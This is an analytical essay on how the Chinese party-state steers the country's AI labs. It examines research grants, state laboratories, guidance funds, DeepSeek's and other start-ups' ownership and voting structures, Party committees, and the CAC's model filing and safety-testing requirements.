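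None of these targets specifies which model a private lab should train. Most measure the size of the industry or the use of AI, and the few about research are too vague to direct it. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of short essays on the new five-year plan, Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management argues that the state changes what is profitable and lets companies decide how to respond. The finance ministry, for example, has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products when public bodies compare bids. According to Sun, Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips before the five-year plan was final, because public-sector customers had come to expect it. This is a clear case of steering through procurement, but influencing which chips a company supports is different from influencing what its researchers study.

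Analysts disagree most about how seriously the leadership takes artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches or exceeds people at almost every intellectual task. Johnson thinks AGI has become a top priority within "the Party's increasingly centralized technology planning apparatus". He traces the phrase 通用人工智能, which he translates as AGI, from local programmes in 2020 to Shanghai's research agenda in April 2025, and finds that the AI+ plan wrote closely related goals into national policy. Writing in the DigiChina collection, Johanna Costigan translates the same phrase as "general-purpose" AI. She thinks it describes a tool with many uses, not necessarily a human-like mind. She adds that the five-year plan mentions the idea once, modestly, and that the government's work report for 2026 omits it.

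The translation alone can't settle this, since a Chinese official could use the phrase in either sense. The way the state divided its funding is better evidence. Foundation models were one of 16 tasks in the 2022 funding round, alongside container ports, steelmaking and crop insurance. A government already committed to a race for AGI would probably not have divided a small budget this way. But that round came before ChatGPT, and Johnson's strongest evidence comes from 2025. American Affairs concludes that Beijing is allowing several approaches to proceed instead of choosing one, which fits both the grants and the plans better than a hidden AGI programme does.

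### The new national system and the national team

Party documents call the method for concentrating effort on key technologies the "new national system". Under the older national system, Mao-era planners built the atomic bomb and the first satellites by assigning scientists and factories to one project under central command. In the new version, the state still chooses strategic problems and gathers resources for them, but it relies on companies and markets for much of the work. According to the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *China AI Strategy*, the basic principles of the 2017 plan already included both using the socialist system to concentrate resources on major AI projects and letting the market lead.

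Johnson describes a division of labour in which the state builds computing centres, pays for AI research programmes and competitions, and sets standards for testing and safety, while firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance are expected to turn breakthroughs into products at scale. He sees this as a single state-directed project. Much of his evidence, though, concerns local initiatives, such as a competition in Inner Mongolia that drew more than 120 companies and one in Anhui that drew more than 300 teams. Winning teams in Anhui could collect provincial subsidies if they set up there. That looks like a province competing for companies, which required no plan from Beijing beyond the general signal that AI was important.

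The science ministry had tried a more direct way of enlisting companies soon after the 2017 plan. In November of that year it chose Baidu to run a "national open innovation platform" for self-driving cars, Alibaba for city management, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. The ministry added the computer-vision firm SenseTime in 2018 and ten more companies in 2019, and the press called the group China's AI "national team". The title brought prestige, and the companies were expected to open their tools to smaller firms, but the state gained no shares from the arrangement and the companies were not put under a common manager.

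Officials mostly chose firms that already led their fields, and their list was a poor guide to which firms would later build large models. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, StepFun and ByteDance were never on it. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were on it and now train large models, but they would have had the money and engineers to do so without being chosen.

The March 2023 reform that created the Central Science and Technology Commission also ended the science ministry's role in reviewing and managing individual grants. The calls for proposals reflect this change. In 2022 the ministry's general office issued the AI guidelines, but the 2025 call came from a separate project office, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Science and Technology's *Application guidelines released for first-batch 2025 projects under China's AI initiative* (2025), and so did the 2026 call. Neither notice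 mentions the Central Science and Technology Commission or indicates that it selects projects.

Although the reform moved strategy to the Party, the 15th Five-Year Plan would let companies make some of the choices. Ben Murphy, who manages translation at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains in the DigiChina collection that state universities and institutes produce a larger share of research breakthroughs in China than in America. Companies often fail to turn these breakthroughs into products. The previous plan called only once for strengthening companies' role in innovation, while the new one devotes a chapter to the subject and promises companies a larger part in national decisions about research. Leading firms working on state-funded projects are to have more autonomy over technical approaches, partners and spending.

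The rules for applicants so far show little sign of this. The AI programme opened its 2026 round three months after the plan appeared. According to NYU Shanghai's summary of the requirements, *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026), each project still had to cover every evaluation indicator in the guidelines. A company might choose how to meet those indicators, but officials set them. Murphy himself thinks the plan has many aspirations but few specifics.

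### The state laboratories

Cities and ministries also set research priorities by founding laboratories. BAAI and three others appear in most accounts of Chinese AI. Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou belongs with these four because a private company helped found it.

| Laboratory | Founders and backers | Models and main work | Ties to companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BAAI, 2018 | Beijing city government and the science ministry | Wu Dao 2.0 (2021), with 1.75 trillion parameters; now also data, testing tools and software | The Tsinghua group behind Zhipu also led work on Wu Dao |
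| Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2020 | Shanghai city government | InternLM models; research grants issued with the city | SenseTime helped to develop the first InternLM |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory, 2018 | National laboratory in Shenzhen, with provincial and city money | PanGu-α (2021), with 200 billion parameters; shared research infrastructure | Huawei helped to develop PanGu-α |
| Beijing Institute for General AI, 2020 | Beijing city government, two ministries, Peking and Tsinghua universities | Agents with basic human cognitive abilities | Founders were public bodies |
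| Zhejiang Lab, 2017 | Zhejiang province, Zhejiang University and Alibaba | Applied research for local industry | Alibaba is a founder |

Figures for staff and budgets are scarcer than lists of founders, but *大模型引领AI新十年，如何潮涨不落* (Li, 2023), a newspaper account of a lecture by BAAI's chief engineer, Lin Yonghua, gives a staff figure of almost 200 full-time researchers. Lin described BAAI's mission as building what underlies popular AI products: base models, datasets, testing tools and software that works across different makes of chip. She said BAAI would release all of it as open source, free for commercial use.

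Lin gave that lecture in June 2023, before the current start-ups led the rankings, so BAAI's work on tools and evaluation was at least partly a choice. Its absence from the top of today's rankings does not mean it failed at what it set out to do. But with 200 researchers and far less money than Alibaba, it had good reason to choose work that companies were neglecting.

The Beijing Institute for General AI works on agents that have something like human core cognition. Its founding director, the computer-vision researcher Song-Chun Zhu, returned from the University of California, Los Angeles, to lead it. The chief executives of companies such as Moonshot and Zhipu expect instead to reach AGI by scaling up language models. In 2023 Beijing's city government endorsed the institute's kind of research when it called for new paths to general AI through robotics and brain-inspired systems. If the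 companies are wrong about scaling, the city will have paid for an alternative, which private investors seldom do.

In its introduction to the Shanghai laboratory, MERICS claims that state-backed laboratories are "frontrunners in advanced AI development" in China, whereas big technology companies have that role in America. This was more plausible in 2021, when BAAI and Peng Cheng were training some of China's largest models, than in 2026, when companies produce the leading ones. On the same page, MERICS shows that ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek lead the consumer market.

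The partnerships in the table were real joint projects. To train PanGu-α, Peng Cheng and Huawei combined a state laboratory's computing centre with a company's chips and engineers. But each partnership involved only one laboratory and one or two companies, working on one model or family of models. Zhejiang Lab is the most formal partnership, because the province, the university and Alibaba share responsibility for the institution. Even so, Alibaba's own teams develop its main models.

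### Where the chain breaks

The 2022 call is evidence against the idea that Chinese planners can produce breakthroughs by ordering them. The ministry identified the right subject before ChatGPT made it famous, and asked for world-leading models within a year. It also asked for training on Chinese chips two months before Washington restricted sales of advanced ones. But recognising the priority early did not give the planners the teams, computing power or luck to win, and that winter the leadership concluded that China had fallen behind. The models that had restored its confidence by 2025 came from a private company, DeepSeek.

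Part of the problem is that many officials act on the same signal at once. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how local governments competed from the start to become national AI hubs, with their own strategies, research parks and subsidies. By the middle of 2023, a science ministry research centre had counted 14 provinces and regions that were developing large models. Wenhui Daily (2023), which reported the count, named at least six models from Shanghai alone, launched over a few months by universities, a state telecoms company and private firms. They were not all copies of one another, since some served different purposes, such as weather forecasting and medicine. But Xi himself complained about the pattern in July 2025. "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?" he asked, naming AI, computing power and electric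 cars.

His question also suggests that Beijing had not been allocating AI projects among the provinces, since he would not have needed to scold them in public if it had. American Affairs notes that the provinces with useful special roles mostly arrived at them through their existing industries and resources, without instructions from the centre. The main exception is data centres, where national planners do assign different tasks to different regions. Hangzhou has its own policy of paying companies to share their work. It offers 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million yuan for products used in manufacturing and heavy industry.

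Central bodies also run overlapping programmes. The 2022 round included AI for scientific research, with up to eight projects in fields from geology to drug design. In March 2023 the science ministry and the National Natural Science Foundation launched another programme, AI for Science, to develop models and platforms for major scientific problems, according to CGTN (2023). Two years later, a technology centre serving Beijing and its neighbouring provinces opened a third, described in NYU Shanghai's *2025 AI-Driven Scientific Research Projects under the National Key R&D Program* (2025). A separate call, translated by CSET, was for explainable AI methods to support China's "dominant" position in international competition. Having four programmes gives a good scientist four chances at a grant, but makes it hard to know what the country as a whole is funding.

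State-funded projects can also be slow to start. Shanghai published its large-model call on 30 April 2025 and planned for work to begin on 1 July, but the selected projects began on 1 November, six months after the call and four months late. This is one city programme, and many Western grants take longer. But Chinese companies now release new models several times a year, so a proposal can be out of date before the money arrives. The ministry seems to have understood this in 2022, when it gave foundation-model projects one year instead of three to five.

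Rules meant to spread grants fairly can also prevent the concentration that the new national system is supposed to bring. In the 2026 round, project leaders may not already be leading another major national project, and core team members may take part in no more than two. Leaders must work on the project for at least six months a year. These are sensible protections against famous professors who collect grants and do little of the work, but they also mean officials can't simply assign the country's best few dozen AI researchers to one programme after another.

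### One research command

No known public programme places China's private frontier labs under one research command. The AI major project comes closest, with a central office, common guidelines and, in the foundation-model task, compulsory tests on one platform. A project under the 2026 rules can bring together up to ten institutions and five sub-projects under one leader, so a researcher at a state university could, in principle, direct work done at Alibaba and Zhipu. But that authority would cover only the funded project. Each company would keep control of its other researchers, computing power and plans for its next model, and could decline to apply.

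The public record is incomplete. Applicants have to log in to see the full research guidelines for 2026, and the round's Chinese title refers to its "public projects", which suggests that the programme may also have non-public ones. Officials could use any such projects to give companies confidential assignments, including work for the armed forces.

If the state directed all the labs jointly, there would be visible signs, though a secret contract with one lab might leave none. Researchers would move between companies or into a new institution, and labs would stop using scarce chips on models that do the same job. In October 2026, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi were still overtaking one another with separate models, each trained at great expense. A national research director could have avoided most of that expense.

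## State money, shares and votes in the AI labs

Shares give the state a claim on a whole company, whereas a research grant only pays for one project. The state's national AI investment fund has 60 billion yuan for buying shares, more than 120 times the science ministry's 2022 round of AI grants. If the party-state were nationalising the labs, the first signs would appear in who owns the labs' shares and who can vote them.

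### How state money reaches a lab

Most state investment moves through government guidance funds, which officials set up to invest public money in favoured industries and attract private money alongside it. Wang, in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, gives their total as 7.7 trillion yuan at the end of 2024. That figure counts money investors have promised rather than money they have paid in, and it includes infrastructure partnerships, without which the total is 6.44 trillion. Nearly a quarter of the capital the funds invested between 2000 and 2023 went to companies connected with AI.

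Three national funds matter most to the AI industry:

- The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, finances chipmakers and their suppliers. It began in 2014 with 138.7 billion yuan, and the government added 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024.
- The National AI Industry Investment Fund dates from January 2025, when the industry and finance ministries set it up days after Washington had tightened its chip controls. Its 60 billion yuan is for young companies across the AI supply chain.
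- A national venture capital guidance fund of 100 billion yuan followed less than a year later, under the NDRC and the finance ministry. It covers AI along with other priority industries such as quantum technology and drugs.

The newest of these funds rarely buys shares itself. It supplies money to three regional funds, which invest in smaller funds usually run by private venture firms. Everyone involved adds conditions. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they move, so they often require a company to reinvest in their area. Venture firms want protection against loss. According to Wang, more than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals oblige the company to buy back the investor's shares, with interest, if it misses a target such as a listing date. In about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. Such a clause can influence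 a founder's decisions much more than a few votes at a shareholders' meeting.

State money also became more important because foreign investors pulled back. They took part in 54.8% of Chinese venture investment by value in 2018 and roughly 20% in 2023. By 2024, state-owned capital made up 82% of new contributions to venture funds. *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) cites a count by the data firm PitchBook in which government-linked investors joined fewer than 10 AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025. The count includes a deal whether those investors supplied 1% of the round or all of it, so it measures how often the state takes part but gives little indication of how much it owns.

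### Economic interest, votes and board rights

An investor's economic interest is its share of a company's profits and of the proceeds if someone buys the company. Votes decide the questions that the law or the company's charter leaves to shareholders. Board rights let an investor appoint a director or veto particular decisions such as a merger. A contract can give an investor any one of these without the others.

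Funds separate them routinely, because most are limited partnerships. The limited partners supply nearly all the money, and a general partner manages it and votes the partnership's shares. Suppose a city supplies 40% of a guidance fund, the fund supplies 25% of a venture partnership, and the partnership owns 10% of a lab. The city's look-through stake is

0.40 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%.

If a buyer paid 100 billion yuan for the lab, the city would receive about 1 billion, before fees. But the venture firm that manages the partnership casts all of the partnership's votes, which are 10% of the lab's total, and the city casts none. If the city's own investment company managed the partnership instead, the city would still get 1% of the money but would cast 10% of the votes. A look-through percentage is therefore a good measure of who gains when a lab does well, but it can be a very poor measure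 of who makes the decisions.

### DeepSeek's June round

Until 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded the lab from his hedge fund and took no outside money. In May that year, press reports said the state was about to become its main backer. China Daily's *State-backed investors eye nation’s top AI startups* relayed reports that the Big Fund was in talks to lead a round of more than 50 billion yuan. Lazarus treated the state's investment as settled, writing of DeepSeek's first outside investment that "the check came from the Chinese government".

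The deal that closed in June had very different terms, according to TrendForce's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion* (2026), which summarised a report in The Information based on unnamed sources. Liang himself put in 20 billion yuan, the internet giant Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. The National AI Industry Investment Fund contributed 1 billion, about 2% of the total. The Big Fund was not listed as an investor, but its third phase had been a founding partner of the AI fund. The May reports may therefore have been right about the source of the money but greatly overstated the amount.

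The AI fund got better terms than the other outside investors, who had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, received no votes in DeepSeek and had to keep their holdings for five years. The fund bought shares in DeepSeek directly, kept its vote and could sell at any time. Reuters repeated these terms in *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* (2026) but could not verify them.

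The company register confirmed part of this account in July, when it listed two new shareholders, the AI fund with about 0.28% and a partnership called Hangzhou Chengli with 8.52%, as 东方财富网 reported in *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). The register shows who invested directly and who invested through the partnership. It does not contain the agreements on votes and lock-ups, so claims about those still depend on The Information's sources.

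The 0.28% stake is roughly consistent with the reported payment and valuation. If 1 billion yuan bought 0.28%, the whole company was worth about 357 billion. Press reports put the valuation at around 330 billion, at which 1 billion would have bought 0.30%. Better figures nearly close this small gap. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) gives the fund's payment as about 980 million yuan, which implies a value of 350 billion. *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (证券时报, 2026) estimates the value at 320 to 350 billion, based on the disclosures of listed companies that had invested indirectly.

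Tencent paid 10 billion yuan for about a third of the partnership, Chengli, so Chengli's investors paid a total of about 30 billion. That price for 8.52% of DeepSeek again values the company at about 352 billion yuan. The state fund therefore seems to have paid the same price per share as Tencent, but to have received a vote and the freedom to sell, which Tencent did not get.

### The October round

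Liang began raising more money within weeks. He suspended the talks in late July, partly out of frustration that remarks attributed to him at an investor meeting had spread online, according to people cited in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). The talks had resumed by early August with a target of 50 billion yuan, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly reopens talks on a RMB50 billion second funding round* (2026). DeepSeek later doubled the target, partly because the price in China of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips had risen from about 15 million to 19 million yuan in four months. It eventually raised about 105.5 billion yuan.

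The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that powerful state-backed institutions were among the investors. According to a Chinese summary of its figures by the technology site 智东西, state investors supplied 27% of the money in this round, compared with 2% in June. They included the telecoms operators China Mobile and China Telecom, the investment bank CICC, CITIC Securities and the insurer China Life.

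Almost all of the money came without votes. The investors joined a new partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, which holds 17.265% of DeepSeek. Liang owns 99% of Chengyan's general partner, which also manages the June partnership, as 刘 noted in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (2026). The general partner supplied 0.0001% of Chengyan's capital but controls all of its votes. China Mobile supplied 7.6522%, which gives it an indirect stake of about 1.3% in DeepSeek but no vote there.

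The AI fund appears to have bought more shares directly. DeepSeek's registered capital rose by 3,471,211 yuan in November, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). Chengyan took up 3,438,974 yuan of this, according to 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026). The remaining 32,237 yuan is about 0.16% of the company. At the price Chengyan's investors paid, that stake would have cost about 980 million yuan, almost exactly what the AI fund had paid in June. The Information's sources said the fund was investing the same amount again. If the fund did buy those shares, it now holds about 0.39%.

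| | June round | October round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money raised | about 51 billion yuan | about 105.5 billion yuan |
| Share supplied by state investors | 2% | 27% |
| Stake of the non-voting partnership created for the round | 8.52% | 17.265% |
| AI fund's direct stake afterwards | 0.28% | about 0.39%, by the calculation above |
| Liang's look-through stake afterwards | 81.6% | about 67.4% |

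State investors put in about 28.5 billion yuan, or 27% of the round, which bought them less than 5% of DeepSeek. Including what remains of the June stake, the state's economic interest is roughly 5%, and less than a tenth of that carries voting rights. The 5% excludes small indirect holdings, such as those that state banks have through a green development fund.

DeepSeek appears to have dictated these terms. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026), an article in the business newspaper STAR Market Daily, reports that the company vetted would-be investors and turned at least one away. Some investors asked for better conditions through their fund managers and were told the terms were not negotiable. One state investor stayed out because its own rules did not allow it to join such a structure. These claims come from people close to the deal, who may overstate how hard it was to join. But the register lists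 China Mobile and China Telecom in the same non-voting partnership as everyone else, which supports their account.

### Moonshot, Zhipu, StepFun and MiniMax

State holdings vary across the other four leading start-ups, and none is close to being state-owned. The figures below are from WireScreen's August 2026 study.

| Company | Founders' position | Government holding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin holds 51.8% of the Beijing company | 18.1% of the Beijing company, through 18 bodies |
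| Zhipu | Eight shareholders who act together hold 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University |
| StepFun | Jiang Daxin held 99% on a register that predates its reorganisation in April 2026 | Shanghai state funds and others; no percentage yet |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie held 22.7% of the shares after a July 2026 share sale; 72.1% of the votes at its January listing | No figure given |

The 18.1% state holding in Moonshot is the largest that WireScreen could measure, and it is divided among 18 very different bodies. The national pension fund holds 7.4 percentage points, Shenzhen's finance bureau 2.7, the central agency that owns state companies 1.3, and the city of Yangzhou 1. The smallest holder, a district office, has 0.1. Nothing suggests that these bodies act together, and since they all invest through funds or partnerships, they would normally leave the voting to fund managers.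 A pension fund that owns part of a start-up through a venture partnership is probably investing for the return.

The total also depends on what a researcher counts as the state. WireScreen lists state enterprises at 4.5% and guidance funds at 3.6% but does not add them to the 18.1%. It also leaves out 1.8% held by state-linked insurers. These percentages cover only the Beijing company, so government bodies' share of the whole group, which includes a foreign holding company, may be smaller.

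State investors have continued to take stakes in the AI labs. China Daily confirmed through its own sources that Moonshot had added a Beijing AI fund, a fund under the Shanghai Guosheng Group and China Mobile to its shareholders, and called this a sign that the "national team" was gathering around a few companies. The same article reported that the venture arm of Meituan, a food delivery company, led the latest round. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told the paper that China Mobile could bring Moonshot steadier access to computing power and hundreds of millions of telecoms customers. Those benefits, on top of the money, would give Moonshot a reason to keep China Mobile happy whether or not China Mobile had a vote.

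The state owns 8.4% of Zhipu if Tsinghua counts as part of the state, and 4.9% if it doesn't. Tsinghua is a public university under the education ministry, but Zhipu came out of one of its departments, and universities in many countries own shares in companies that their professors start. The eight shareholders who vote together hold over three times as much as all the public bodies combined.

MiniMax's founder does not need a majority of the shares to control the company, because each of his shares carries more than one vote. The largest outside shareholder is Alibaba, with 12.6%. An outsider who wanted influence, whether Alibaba or a state fund, would have to persuade the founder.

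StepFun has the closest ties to a local government. Shanghai state funds, China Life and Pudong Venture Capital joined a January 2026 funding round worth more than 5 billion yuan. In May the company raised nearly $2.5 billion more from hardware makers and an investment company that the Hong Kong government owns, according to 凤凰网科技's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026). StepFun was then preparing to list in Hong Kong.

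On 24 November the Party's anti-corruption agency announced an investigation of Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party chief, and shortly afterwards StepFun and Infinigence, a supplier of computing power, suspended their planned listings. *Chinese AI Firms Halt Hong Kong IPO Plans* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this to a Reuters report that cited two people familiar with the matter. Chen had championed both companies, and the investigation put Shanghai's state-backed technology investments under review. If the report is right, StepFun lost control over the timing of its listing, possibly its largest financial decision so far, without any state shareholder having to cast a vote. The episode also fits poorly with the idea of a planned takeover, since the disruption came from one part of the party-state investigating another.

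### Special management shares

Special management shares, or golden shares, give the state a seat on a company's board for very little money. The best-known cases are at units of ByteDance and Alibaba, and both predate the current contest over AI models.

In April 2021 a company owned by three state bodies bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese unit, which runs the video app Douyin and the news app Toutiao. One of the three owners was an investment fund that the CAC, the internet regulator, had helped to create. The stake came with one of the unit's three board seats, which went to an official who had worked for the regulator. The Financial Times reported in January 2023 that the charter gave this director a say in strategy, investment plans and senior appointments, and authority over content. In the same month, the regulator's fund took 1% of an Alibaba media unit in Guangzhou and also got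 a seat on its board.

These rights are strong on paper. A director who can vote on investment plans could vote against funding a new model, and one vote in three matters if the other two directors disagree. But no public record shows either director forcing or blocking a decision about AI research. The reported purpose was to supervise news and video, which the state already controlled through licences. TikTok, ByteDance's international video app, told American politicians that the 2021 stake existed to satisfy Chinese rules for news services and gave the state no part in TikTok's business. TikTok has an interest in saying so, but its account is consistent with where the state invested. The state bought a stake in the company that publishes to Chinese users, not in ByteDance's parent, which is registered in the Cayman Islands.

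Of the stakes in the five start-ups, the AI fund's stake in DeepSeek looks most like a special management share, because it is tiny and carries rights that other outside investors lack. But accounts of the deal mention only an ordinary vote, not a board seat or veto. At ByteDance, the influence came from the terms attached to the 1% stake, since an ordinary shareholder with 1% would have had almost none.

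### Party committees

The Party can also work inside a company without owning any of it. Its constitution requires a Party organisation in every workplace with at least three Party members, and company law obliges firms to accommodate one. The organisation's formal powers depend on who owns the company. In a state-owned enterprise, the Party committee discusses and decides major matters. In a private company, its tasks are to carry out Party policy, see that the firm obeys the law, and look after relations with staff. A private lab's Party committee therefore has no formal right to decide which model the lab builds next or who heads its research.

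Informally, the Party committee may do more, since it gives officials a permanent contact inside the firm and can report what it hears. ByteDance is again the most visible example. In April 2018 regulators shut down one of its popular apps, which users filled with jokes and crude videos. The founder, Zhang Yiming, published an apology promising to strengthen the Party's work in the company and to raise the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The company did change its behaviour, at considerable cost, but the pressure came from the regulator and not from the Party committee, which gained influence as a result.

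There is less evidence on the frontier start-ups. Seven of the 52 leading figures on the list WireScreen used are Party members, including officials, laboratory directors and one chief executive. This count does not measure the Party's influence, because a Party committee can matter at a company whose founder never joined. It does suggest that people do not come to run AI companies in China through a Party career, though they might still come to run state laboratories that way.

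### What state money and contracts do to companies

Registers and charters show what the state could do with its holdings. The economists Martin Beraja, David Yang, Noam Yuchtman and their colleagues have studied what happens to AI companies after the state becomes their investor or customer.

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), co-written by Wenwei Peng, compares government venture funds with private ones. Between 2000 and 2023, the government funds invested in more than 9,600 AI firms. They invested across more of the country than private funds did and chose companies that looked weaker at the time. Those companies then grew faster than the ones private funds had chosen. Private investors also tended to invest in companies that government funds had already backed, especially when the government fund came from the company's home town and the company had few results to show.

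One explanation is that local officials know things about local companies that investors in Beijing or Shenzhen do not, and that other investors learn from where the officials invest. Another is that private investors expect a company with a government shareholder to get contracts and permits more easily. Faster growth is also easier from a low base. The study compares groups of firms that officials and investors selected for their own reasons, so it cannot fully separate good judgement from the benefits of official favour. Under either explanation, a small public stake can redirect much larger private sums, and officials who want more companies in a field need not control any of them.

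The group's work on contracts has a stronger design. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023) examined facial-recognition companies that sold software to Chinese police forces. Some forces had many surveillance cameras, and so plenty of video for training a supplier's systems, while others had few. The economists found that companies increased their software output more after winning a contract if the police force had more video, and the additional software included products for commercial customers. Since firms in both groups had won police contracts, the prestige and income of a contract cannot easily explain the difference, which leaves access to data as the likely cause.

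*AI-tocracy* (2023), a companion study with Andrew Kao, matched 9,267 incidents of unrest with almost 3 million government procurement contracts. Local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and the purchases reduced later protest. In the two years after winning a contract, companies produced about 49% more software than before.

These findings can be reconciled with Cheng and Lim's, who reported that officials restrict what companies may do with government data. A company may have to return or delete police video and still keep what its engineers and algorithms learned from it, and the rules have tightened since the 2010s, when most of these contracts were signed. The results do not apply well to language models. Police video was scarce and directly useful for recognising faces, but no government office has a comparable store of material for a lab like DeepSeek,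 whose models learn mostly from text. The facial-recognition companies did, however, turn towards the state's needs because the state was a good customer, without any change in who owned them, and that finding is relevant to language-model labs too.

### What a vote of less than half a percent can do

The AI fund's vote makes no difference to most decisions at DeepSeek. Under Chinese company law, changing a limited company's charter, raising capital or merging the company needs two-thirds of the votes, unless the charter requires a larger majority. Liang's look-through stake, at 67.4%, is just above that threshold. With the shares of the two partnerships he manages, he can probably control almost 92% of the votes.

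A direct shareholder has some rights besides voting. It can read the minutes of shareholders' meetings and the board's resolutions, and can ask to inspect the accounts. An investor in the partnership, such as Tencent, depends on what Liang's management company passes on. The AI fund can therefore see more of what DeepSeek is doing than Tencent can, although it invested a fraction as much. The state has gained some information about the company, but no right to decide its leaders, research or releases.

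The fund's special terms show that it was not an ordinary investor in DeepSeek. Liang gave the state fund a vote but refused votes to Tencent, which paid ten times as much. He may have had no choice, and if he could not refuse the fund a vote, he might not refuse its advice either. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that the state controls DeepSeek, but Liang conceded very little. If the state could have demanded whatever it wanted, it is hard to see why it would have settled for 0.28% with an ordinary vote when the regulator's fund had obtained a board seat at ByteDance for 1%. State companies also put over 27 billion yuan into the October round and accepted no votes at all.

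They may not have needed any, because the state decides whether DeepSeek can release a model to the public and would have to approve the Shanghai listing that the company is reportedly preparing. Either power gives the state far more influence than a 0.4% vote. But if so, the stake is not evidence of control, and the argument for state control rests entirely on regulatory powers that apply equally to companies in which the state owns no shares.

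DeepSeek's conduct is only weak evidence. According to Fan and Li, its managers have told potential investors that research comes before revenue, and Liang promised at least one investor meeting that the company would keep releasing open models. He may have made that promise before the state fund's money arrived. Officials have also praised open models, so the promise doesn't show whose wishes would prevail in a conflict.

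Better evidence may come from the prospectus that DeepSeek reportedly plans to file around the end of 2026 for its Shanghai listing. A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its controlling shareholder and any special rights that investors hold, so the prospectus should disclose any veto or right to appoint a director that the AI fund has.

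## What AI companies must report to the state and share with each other

The national AI fund can inspect DeepSeek's accounts because it owns shares in the company. Officials learn much more about the labs through legal duties that apply to every company. Companies must file with regulators when they launch a product and report to them when something goes wrong. Police and intelligence services can demand help. Information can also pass between labs when a company publishes its work or is ordered to share. The law and the evidence differ for each of these channels, so proof that labs report to the internet regulator does not show that they also report to intelligence officers or to their rivals.

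### Filing a model with the internet regulator

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first file the model with the CAC. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required this since August 2023. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A lab can therefore train a model, test it and use it in its own research without filing it.

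The city of Guangzhou has published a guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, which sets out the procedure:

1. The company contacts the CAC's office in its province and collects the filing form.
2. It assesses its own model, writes up the results and sets up test accounts for the officials.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and submits it again.
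4. The CAC in Beijing reviews the documents and the model a second time. If the model passes, it receives a filing number, which the CAC publishes. If it fails, the company has to start the filing again.

Only Beijing can approve a model for public release, although a province can block one. This is centralisation in the strict sense, because one body has this power over every lab.

The company submits a safety assessment, its user agreement and privacy policy, its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also describes how the model works and the data used to train it. Officials receive two kinds of test account, one with the company's additional content filters and one without. The second shows them the model's own output, which ordinary users may never see.

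Guangzhou's list does not include the model's weights (the trained parameters) or its source code. Companies must provide information about their training data, but the guide does not require them to hand over the data itself. The list is open-ended, so an official could ask for more. Article 19 of the Interim Measures also requires companies under inspection to explain the source, scale and type of their training data and to give any "necessary" technical and data support. An official could try to interpret that wording broadly enough to cover weights, though there is no known case of the CAC demanding them.

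Several leading labs already publish the weights of their main models, so handing over weights would reveal little. They keep their training data, failed experiments and unfinished models secret, and the filing covers only the training data.

According to Sabio's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide for foreign companies from a firm that sells help with filings, the company also describes the model's architecture, training methods, computing resources and any outside services it depends on. Sabio adds that delays are common when the documents do not match the product. The regulator can check a chatbot's answers itself, but it relies on the company's documents for most of the other information.

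### What the tests measure

The benchmark for these reviews is *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China that has been in force since November 2025. It lists 31 kinds of risk. The first group concerns "socialist core values" and begins with incitement to subvert state power. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations, harm to individuals and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

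| Item | Minimum in the standard |
| --- | --- |
| Blocked keywords | 10,000, updated weekly |
| Test questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000, updated monthly; at least 90% of sampled answers must be free of the risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500, on subjects such as China's political system, history and heroic martyrs |
| Training data checked by hand | 4,000 items for each medium, such as text or images; at least 96% acceptable |
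| Training data checked by software | 10% of the total; at least 98% acceptable |

Without the questions that a model must not refuse, a company could pass by training its chatbot to decline every question about China.

Checking training data this way requires someone to read samples of it. The standard is written for companies assessing themselves, but it also serves as a reference for regulators and outside evaluators. An inspector who followed it would see several thousand items from a lab's training data, along with contracts and collection records. This would be intrusive, but no one could rebuild a dataset of billions of items from a few thousand of them.

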